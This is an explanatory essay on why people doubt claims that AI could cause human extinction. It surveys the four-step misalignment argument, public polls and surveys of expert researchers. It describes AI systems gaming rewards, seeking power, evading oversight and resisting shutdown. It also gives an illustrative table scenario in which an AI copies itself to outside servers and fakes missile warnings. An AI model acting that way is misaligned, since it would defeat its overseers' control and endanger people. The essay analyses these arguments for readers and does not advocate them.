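# Why people doubt that AI could cause human extinction, and why they ask for detailed scenarios

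## The claim that AI could end humanity, and what it means to doubt it

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence (AI), published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, head the list of signatories. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed. More than 350 others signed, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

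The statement was deliberately short. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter because more people would be able to agree on it. As a result, it did not explain how the extinction would come about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not specify the risks, their severity or any way to reduce them.

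Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected to the statement in an article that Stuff (2023) carried the same week. He respected the signatories, favoured reducing any such risk and was prepared to work on it himself. But he wrote that its wording was bound to cause alarm and that the people behind it had offered "no tangible scenario". Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reacted similarly in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* People were still asking for a scenario in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI might destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* put the question as "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?"

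### The argument in four steps

Most people who claim that AI could end humanity rely on a general argument rather than a particular story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), gives one of the fullest versions, with six premises and a probability for each. In simplified form, the argument has four steps.

The first is that AI becomes more capable than people. A superintelligence is an AI that is much more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, and nobody has built one. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build very capable systems that plan and act on their own, and that companies and governments will have strong incentives to do so. Some writers think the argument can start from less capable systems. Sienicki and Sienicki note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that more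 limited systems can already be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to decisions that matter.

The second step is that the AI's aims may not match ours. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. "Aim" here means only the outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists it as a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. Misalignment arises because developers train these systems towards something they can measure, instead of writing the aims in by hand, and the measure often captures only part of what they want. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that training may optimise a language model to predict the next word in a text, while the developer wants a product that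 gives accurate and helpful answers.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes small experiments that show two ways this goes wrong. In one, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In the other, the reward was fine, but an agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the aim of collecting keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence making the same kind of error. Told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it gives every living person tumours to run more trials.

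Thorstad, who thinks the argument that AI could end humanity has much weaker support than its defenders suppose, points out that a system which slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned but would harm nobody. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to what happens to people, or so much weight to something else that their fate hardly counts.

In the third step, the AI gains the means to act on its aims. Defenders of this step appeal to "instrumental convergence", the idea that a few things, such as money, computing power and influence, are useful for almost any purpose. A system with nearly any aim would therefore have a reason to acquire power, even if it had no hostility toward people. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it couldn't achieve its aim once switched off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,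 defends a version of this argument and finds that agents with most possible final goals tend by default to seek power, if they choose sensible means to their ends.

Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise have several aims that limit one another. Even an AI that does seek power may seek only a modest amount, while the argument requires it to seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. That is a far stronger claim than that power is useful, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the weaker claim supports the stronger one.

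The last step is that people cannot stop it. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, the usual argument is that a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans could neither control it nor bargain with it. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is more concrete. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, control may fail if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. The report judged that the systems of the time could not bring about such a loss of control, although Axios mentions more recent cases of AI agents acting on their own in harmful ways.

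### From losing control to extinction

If all four steps hold, people have lost control of a powerful system, but a further argument is needed to show that everybody dies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests two ways this could happen. The AI might kill people on purpose, for example to prevent them from building a rival AI. Or people might die as a side effect, because the AI reshapes the world for a goal that doesn't include human survival.

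Sienicki and Sienicki insist that this part needs its own evidence. People live in many places and conditions, and some could adapt to severe disruption, so a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself kill everyone. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that also includes any equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. If people lived on in comfort but machines made all the important decisions and nobody could ever change that, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Carlsmith's six premises lead to existential catastrophe through disempowerment, so a person could accept all of them and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

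The informal term p(doom) blurs this distinction. It stands for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people differ on what counts as doom and what period the estimate covers. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Comparing two people's numbers may therefore not show how much they agree, even if both answer "10%".

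### Misuse as a separate route

The four steps describe an AI that escapes human control, but AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while following human instructions. A terrorist group or a government might use it to design a biological weapon, for instance, even if the AI had no unintended aims and did not resist shutdown. According to DW, Bengio sees a malicious person with a powerful AI as the main way such a system might come to work against humanity.

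Solving misalignment can still leave the risk of misuse. A fully aligned system pursues human goals by definition, so it will work towards bad outcomes if the people in charge are thoughtless or malicious, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes clear. Someone who believes that engineers will solve misalignment therefore has a reason to dismiss the four-step argument, but has not yet addressed the risk from weapons. Researchers often add a third category, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2025) lists as structural risks. These arise from the way many people and institutions use AI, for example when competitors each cut back on safety for fear of falling behind.

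In practice the routes can be hard to tell apart. Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) carried an AFP report in which a computer science professor said AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems". A misaligned AI might do this for reasons of its own, or a hostile state might order it. Preventing the launch would require different safeguards in each case, even though the outcome would be the same.

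### Four levels of detail

That remark about nuclear war is more specific than the 2023 statement and much less specific than a novel. People who ask "how, exactly?" could want any of four levels of detail. The table describes the same imaginary risk at each level.

| Level | The same risk at that level |
|---|---|
| Bare probability | There is a 10% chance that AI will kill every human being by 2050. |
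| General mechanism | An AI much more capable than people, with an aim that nobody intended, gets rid of them because they stand in its way. |
| Pathway | The AI evades oversight, sends false missile warnings to nuclear powers, sets off a war, and then cuts the survivors off from food until none are left. |
| Scenario | In 2041 a system that plans routes for a shipping firm copies itself to outside servers, fakes a missile launch on Russian radar during a crisis in the Baltic, and after the war seizes the last working ports and grain stores, where the last survivors starve in 2049. |

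A pathway is a series of causal steps from AI development to extinction. A scenario is a pathway with specific actors, dates and events. Everyday usage is looser, and journalists often call a mechanism a scenario.

Public claims exist at every level. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years, and its headline gave a probability but no mechanism. The four-step argument gives a general mechanism. Sienicki and Sienicki give a template for pathways: a hazardous process has effects in the real world, the effects spread, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They say each transition needs its own support, since evidence for one link is not evidence for the whole chain. They decline to write a single detailed story of humanity's destruction. The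 2023 statement is below the lowest level because it contains no number. Cristianini's word "scenario" suggests the highest level, although a well-supported pathway might have answered much of his complaint.

### Three kinds of discounting

Doubt also varies, because people can discount the claim in three ways. One person may give it a low credence, meaning that they assign it a low probability, such as one in a million. Another may put the probability of extinction from AI at one in ten but give it a low priority, thinking that governments should deal with climate change first. A third may accept both the probability and the urgency but go on working, voting and spending exactly as before.

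None of these implies the others. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can consistently give the risk a high priority. Cristianini questioned the warning and offered to work on the problem anyway. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei endorsed the priority in writing, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Critics took this as a sign that they did not mean it, but the head of a company might also believe that having a careful developer in the lead makes everyone safer, so behaviour alone does not show how likely a person thinks extinction is.

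*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both views, which makes it hard to divide them into believers and deniers. The sample is small, only about one in ten of those Field contacted replied, and the questions concerned catastrophe in general rather than extinction. Different kinds of doubt are also easy to confuse. Field classifies the view that the risks are overstated as an objection about priority, but many respondents may have read it as a question about probability.

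People may also fail to act for reasons that have little to do with doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early but may leave society exposed if they wait for better evidence. A minister may therefore wait even while taking the risk quite seriously.

It is unclear whether audiences discount the claim. People who complain that the public refuses to listen assume that it does, but in 2023 the Center for AI Safety was already citing a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, and recent polls also fit poorly with the idea of a dismissive public. The results depend heavily on the question. Asking about likelihood can show whether people think extinction is improbable, but pollsters need to have people rank it against other problems to find out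 whether they consider it a low priority. Surveys also record only what people say they do about the risk, not what they actually do.

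## What polls of the public show

Nearly three-quarters of American adults are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked British adults in 2024 to list three likely causes of human extinction, only about 9% mentioned AI. People can cite one poll or the other to argue that the public is alarmed or that it ignores the danger. The two countries may differ a little, but most of the gap probably comes from the different questions.

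Other polls fall in between. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a survey that the London firm Public First ran for the news outlet Politico. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a poll by the American magazine The Argument. The polling company YouGov has asked about the subject in several ways, including a question about concern (YouGov, 2026) and a list of possible causes of extinction (YouGov, 2025).

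| Poll | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30, 2026; US adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat (total 73%) |
| Politico and Public First | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate (total 63%) |
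| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | How concerned they are, "if at all", that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 27% somewhat (total 45%) |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | Which of a list of threats are "most likely to cause human extinction" (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
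| Rethink Priorities | July 31–August 2, 2024; 1,452 British adults | Which three things, in their own words, are likeliest to cause extinction within 100 years | About 9% named AI |

Timing explains some of the spread. The two polls with the highest figures came after the public warnings of September 2026. Answers to the same question over time help show how much opinion changes with events.

### One question over three years

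YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could cause "the end of the human race." In April 2023, 46% of an unusually large sample of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov found 43% that November. The share was down to 36% at the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). In spring 2026 it was 45%.

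The total was therefore almost the same after three years of rapid progress in AI. Most of these samples had about a thousand people and a margin of error of around four points, so the dip in 2024 was probably real, but the difference between 43% and 45% means little. The share who called themselves "very concerned" stayed between 16% and 19% in every round for which YouGov gives it separately.

In September 2026, 61% of American liberals were worried about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern among conservatives, who had been slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, was almost unchanged at 44%. The gap was wider on a more general question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and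 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Public First's question about the destruction of humanity divided people less. According to Anadolu Agency, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

Events cannot explain everything, however. YouGov's 45% and The Argument's 27% are only two months apart, and both date from before the September warnings.

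### How YouGov changed its question

The large YouGov poll of April 2023 drew criticism on social media and in the press. Before asking about the end of the human race, YouGov asked respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they would support a pause in some AI development. The pause question mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that this had frightened people into a gloomier answer, and that the main question presupposed that AI could end humanity.

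YouGov responded within days with a redesigned poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to the end. YouGov first asked about the end of humanity from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, then asked how likely AI and eight other threats each were to end the human race. Respondents who said this was impossible for a given threat (10% in the case of AI) were not asked how concerned they were about it.

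The result barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the order of the questions had not produced the first figure. YouGov also tested three versions of the question about a pause on randomly chosen groups. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it also cited their critics. The wording therefore made little difference either.

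In the redesigned poll, AI ranked fifth of the nine threats. About 66% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war. The figure was 53% for pandemics, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 42% for an act of God, 37% for an asteroid, 31% for a global inability to have children and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, people evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" quite easily.

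YouGov also noticed that only 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race when asked early in the poll, before it had named any cause. That is lower than the figure for AI alone and far lower than the figure for nuclear weapons, even though anyone who fears that either will end humanity has reason to fear that humanity will end. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it. The fallacy concerns probability, and respondents were reporting concern, but naming a cause still seems to have brought out worries that the general question did not. YouGov's 2026 polling shows a weaker sign of the same effect. In February and March, 41% of Americans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a month later 45% said so about AI. The margins of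 error overlap, but the broader question should, if anything, have produced the higher figure.

### Concern and likelihood

A person who is "very concerned" that AI will end the human race may think it probable, think it improbable but terrible, or feel anxious when they think about it. Rethink Priorities (2023) raised this ambiguity in a study designed to check YouGov's results, and asked about worry and likelihood separately.

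YouGov's redesigned poll shows that people's concern about a possible cause of extinction can differ from how likely they think it is. In the poll, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some people who expect a divine judgment do not dread it. The figures for AI were close, with 46% concerned and 44% thinking the outcome at least somewhat likely. However, more people were concerned about AI than about an asteroid, even though more thought an asteroid was likely to wipe out humanity.

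The question behind the 44% figure also set no deadline, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the year 3000 could have called it likely. Rethink Priorities gave its 2,444 American respondents deadlines, and the numbers were much lower. It estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. For both periods the most common answer was "not at all likely". The two organisations used different scales, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, but a claim about the next ten years is harder to accept than one about all future time.

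Quinnipiac's question is easier to agree with than either of these. It refers to systems that could potentially threaten human survival, and a threat may not lead to extinction, so even people who think extinction is improbable can say they are concerned. If both Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27% are accurate, many Americans are worried about an outcome they do not expect.

Some respondents may also have no settled view for the right question to reveal. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) described a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo. In the same survey, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Five months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. It seems more plausible that many people will call either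 statement likely if they see it by itself than that opinion shifted in those five months.

### AI alone and AI on a list

AI ranks low when people have to choose between threats. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed. Nuclear war got 42%, and a pandemic, the next lowest, got 8%. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, which allowed up to three choices, 16% chose AI. That was less than for nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and slightly more than for volcanoes and tsunamis (15%).

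These questions measure how people rank threats, not how large they think each risk is. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that nuclear war will end humanity and a 20% chance that AI will. By most standards she takes AI extremely seriously, but if she can choose only one threat, she will be counted among the 96% who did not choose AI. A low share on a list is therefore weak evidence that people think the claim is improbable, and better evidence that they would put other dangers first.

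A question about AI alone gives respondents no other risk to compare it with, so the resulting percentage cannot show whether they worry more about AI than about an asteroid.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

A list of risks also prompts people to think of AI. The British survey by Rethink Priorities avoided this by asking people to write in the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". About 58% wrote climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids or other cosmic events, 10% natural disasters, and 9% AI.

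When YouGov showed Britons a list of threats in 2023, about 17% chose AI. Most people filled all three blanks in the open question but picked only about two items from the list, which should have made every threat more common in the open answers. Climate change did rise, from 38% on the list to 58% in the open answers, but AI fell by almost half.

Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI on their own, but find it plausible once somebody mentions it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, whereas an item on a pollster's list is obviously an acceptable answer. An earlier American study by Rethink Priorities provides a little evidence for the second explanation. It asked people for their own view and also had them guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within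 ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who held that view themselves. People sometimes attribute to others an opinion they are reluctant to admit. But respondents may also just have overestimated how alarmed everyone else was, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

The unprompted figure is also low outside Britain. When the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that informs the public about such dangers, asked the same kind of open question, about 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch ones included AI. All these surveys predate the events of 2026, however. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after that September's warnings, and a new open question might well produce a higher figure.

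### Words and percentages

Public First's 63% depends on what people take "moderate" to mean, because it includes the 26% who chose that word. The other 37% saw a significant risk or near certainty. One respondent might call a one in ten chance moderate, while another might think it far too small for that word.

In a separate survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A campaigner could therefore report that half of Americans put the risk at about 15% or more, while a sceptic could use the same data to report that the typical answer was about 1%.

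The median is surprisingly high compared with the verbal answers. If half of Americans put the chance at 15% or more, but only 22% call extinction from AI at least moderately likely within fifty years, many of them must consider 15% less than moderately likely, unless they expect most of the danger to come late in the century.

People's estimates are also unstable. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by the psychologists Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century from all causes at 5%. That is a third of the 15% the other study found for AI alone, even though extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. The two studies had different participants and questions, but a gap this large suggests that people are partly making up their percentages on the spot. A figure such as 15% is best read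 as showing only that many people do not regard the risk as negligible.

### Harm from people and harm from machines

Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said people, and 33% said AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

Quinnipiac's question was a forced choice, so the result shows which of the two stories people find easier to believe. The 33% does not measure how many people fear autonomous AI. Asked about that by itself, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026). Misuse involves a familiar sort of villain with a new tool, while the argument about misaligned systems also requires people to accept a new sort of agent whose motives are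 hard to picture. People who resist that argument may already accept the one about misuse, although "harm to humanity" includes much that falls short of extinction.

People find less dramatic harms even easier to believe in. In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans about fifteen of them. It found that 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, which are fabricated video and audio, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% about loss of privacy, 45% about job replacement and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. The fewest people, 37%, were very concerned about AI reinforcing society's biases, but that was still about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

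### Why belief does not become priority

The polls described so far measured belief in the risk, or something close to it. The Argument also asked voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Jain reported that 25% of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. The headline's phrase "don't care" goes too far, because a voter can care a good deal about the issue they rank third.

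Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter considers AI a top political issue. If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without making AI a top issue, only about 2% both expect extinction and make AI a top issue. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction, compared with about one in eighteen (4 in 73) of everyone else. The published percentages are rounded, so these rates are rough and there may be no real difference between them.

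Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. Rethink Priorities did not ask how much they worried about other things, so we can't tell whether AI is unusual in this respect.

One possible explanation is that people worry less about a danger fifty years away than about this month's rent. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already arrived. YouGov's figures from spring 2026 also fit this explanation, with 61% of Americans expecting AI to affect society a lot and only 19% expecting it to affect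 their own lives a lot.

The belief that extinction is far off probably doesn't fully explain why so few voters who expect it rank AI near the top of their concerns. In the Rethink Priorities study, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years was about two-fifths of the share who thought so for fifty. If the same proportion held among voters in The Argument's poll, about 11% of the electorate would expect extinction soon, but only 2% both expect it and rank AI near the top. This is a rough check, because it combines two polls taken three years apart, but it suggests that many people think extinction may be close and still vote on other issues.

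Another suggestion is that people can worry about only so much, so inflation or a war makes them worry less about AI. A question that allows only two answers imposes such a limit, but concern itself does not seem to be scarce. In YouGov's 2023 poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine ways humanity could end. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI (60% against 30%), and they were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and aliens. One worry seems to accompany another more often than it displaces it. Attention and votes are still limited, so this explanation accounts for why people rank their concerns, but not for why they rank AI so low.

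Polls suggest that avoiding thoughts of death is not the main reason people doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Some psychologists hold that people push such thoughts out of their minds, and human extinction includes one's own death. But this should apply equally to nuclear war, and two-thirds of Americans say they are concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Britons also had no difficulty listing three ways in which everyone might die. People don't avoid the question about AI either. In spring 2026, 18% said they were unsure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, the same share as for AI helping criminals. Avoidance could still keep the subject out of people's thoughts when they aren't being polled, which a survey would be poor at detecting.

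Perhaps people do not care more about extinction because they see nothing they could do about it. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may worry more about harms such as job loss because they can plan for them. People do have clear views on policy. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Public First's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. But these measures give individuals nothing to do themselves, and agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. The polls are consistent with the idea that people would care more if they had a useful way to act, but they do not test it.

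Distrust of the people giving the warnings is a weaker explanation for doubt about extinction than it looks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Some of these leaders also warn of extinction, so listeners might dismiss the warnings as advertising. But only 26% of Public First's respondents saw such statements as marketing, while about half thought that the leaders sincerely believed them. People who distrust the companies also have an extra reason to fear what they are building. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Low trust seems to go together with a demand for outside control at least as much as with indifference.

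The data fit best with the simpler idea that people who worry about AI are mostly worried about things other than extinction. In Rethink Priorities' polling, worry was less closely associated with a belief in extinction than with a general expectation that AI would do more harm than good. The researchers suggest that job loss and social disruption are more concrete and easier to imagine. If that is right, unemployment could make AI a top political issue while the prospect of extinction continued to have little influence on how people voted.

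### How bad people think extinction would be

All these explanations assume that a person who believes in the danger ought to put it first, but people may not share that assumption. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that going from near-extinction to extinction is far worse than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. Most participants agreed that extinction would be bad and that humanity should prevent it. But in the basic version of the experiment, only about a quarter thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was worse than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

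The researchers concluded that people think mainly of the immediate deaths and suffering, and by that measure losing the first 80% of humanity is worse than losing the remaining 20%. When the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences, about half of the participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad, and when they described the future that humanity would lose as extremely good, a large majority did. Without prompting, most people treat extinction as one very large disaster among others. Arguments that prioritize extinction because billions of people might live later therefore start from a premise that much of the audience does not use.

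Coleman, Caviola and colleagues ran six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China to measure how much priority people give to preventing human extinction. Participants saw it as a global priority that deserved far more resources than it gets, but they did not rank it above every other problem. They said extinction would have to be around 30% likely before preventing it became the highest priority, which is six times the median American estimate of its probability this century.

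By that standard, many people who worry about AI but rank it below the cost of living are being consistent, because they think the risk is real but too small to come first. It is harder to say this of the 27% in The Argument's poll who said AI is likely to cause extinction. They presumably put the chance above 30%, yet thirteen out of fourteen of them named other issues.

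## What experts estimate and where they disagree

The median AI researcher gives about a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have put the chance well below 1%, while a group of specialists chosen because they were concerned about the risk put it at 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried and unworried forecasters together to debate the risk, and they did not come close to agreeing either time.

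### The survey of AI researchers

The 5% comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked every respondent to assume that machines will one day do all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It later asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

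| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 16% | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI | 661 | 19% | 10% | 51% |
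| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14% | 5% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The survey's 16% figure is therefore an average of widely differing answers, and most respondents gave a lower number.

The estimates for loss of control should not be higher than those for AI advances in general, because the general question also covers loss of control. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random to large groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the mean for loss of control was also higher when it asked both questions in 2022. Naming a cause may have made respondents more worried, as it seemed to in YouGov's polls. Some respondents may also have misread the loss-of-control question as asking what would happen if people could not control AI.

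Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by about two percentage points and left the median unchanged, so most researchers who fear this outcome apparently expect it within a century. The question about extremely bad outcomes produced the lowest mean, which is more surprising because respondents had to assume the existence of a technology that may never be built. Perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes reminded them of the good ones.

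None of these questions is solely about the death of every human. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. The survey therefore supports claims about existential catastrophe better than claims about extinction.

The median researcher also gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in 2016 and 2022. But the share who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, according to the version of the study that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

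About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of eleven traits listed, power-seeking was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance of appearing in some advanced AI system by 2043.

Like the public, researchers also tend to believe in a danger without making it their top priority. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives people what they ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 55% said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers apparently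 take the risk seriously but think other people worry about it for bad reasons.

### Who answered

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to respond. The survey's organisers also have ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good possible, in which fear of an AI catastrophe is common. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace replied that such criticism was probably hard to prevent.

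If researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond to the survey as everyone else, their true share would be about 17% instead of 38%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 23%. A commenter in the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought a threefold difference was implausibly large, because AI Impacts had presented the survey as about progress in AI, without mentioning risk.

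The answers themselves give better evidence on whether people took part because they were worried about AI. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few left in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate was still 5%, and AI Impacts argues that they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk. People in industry were much less likely to respond than academics, but the median was 5% for both groups.

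That makes it hard to attribute the 5% to a few activists, but it also means that many respondents were estimating something they had hardly considered. In a different study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower after they had seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply somewhat to researchers. AI Impacts doubts that the effect is large, because someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents wrote 10% or more.

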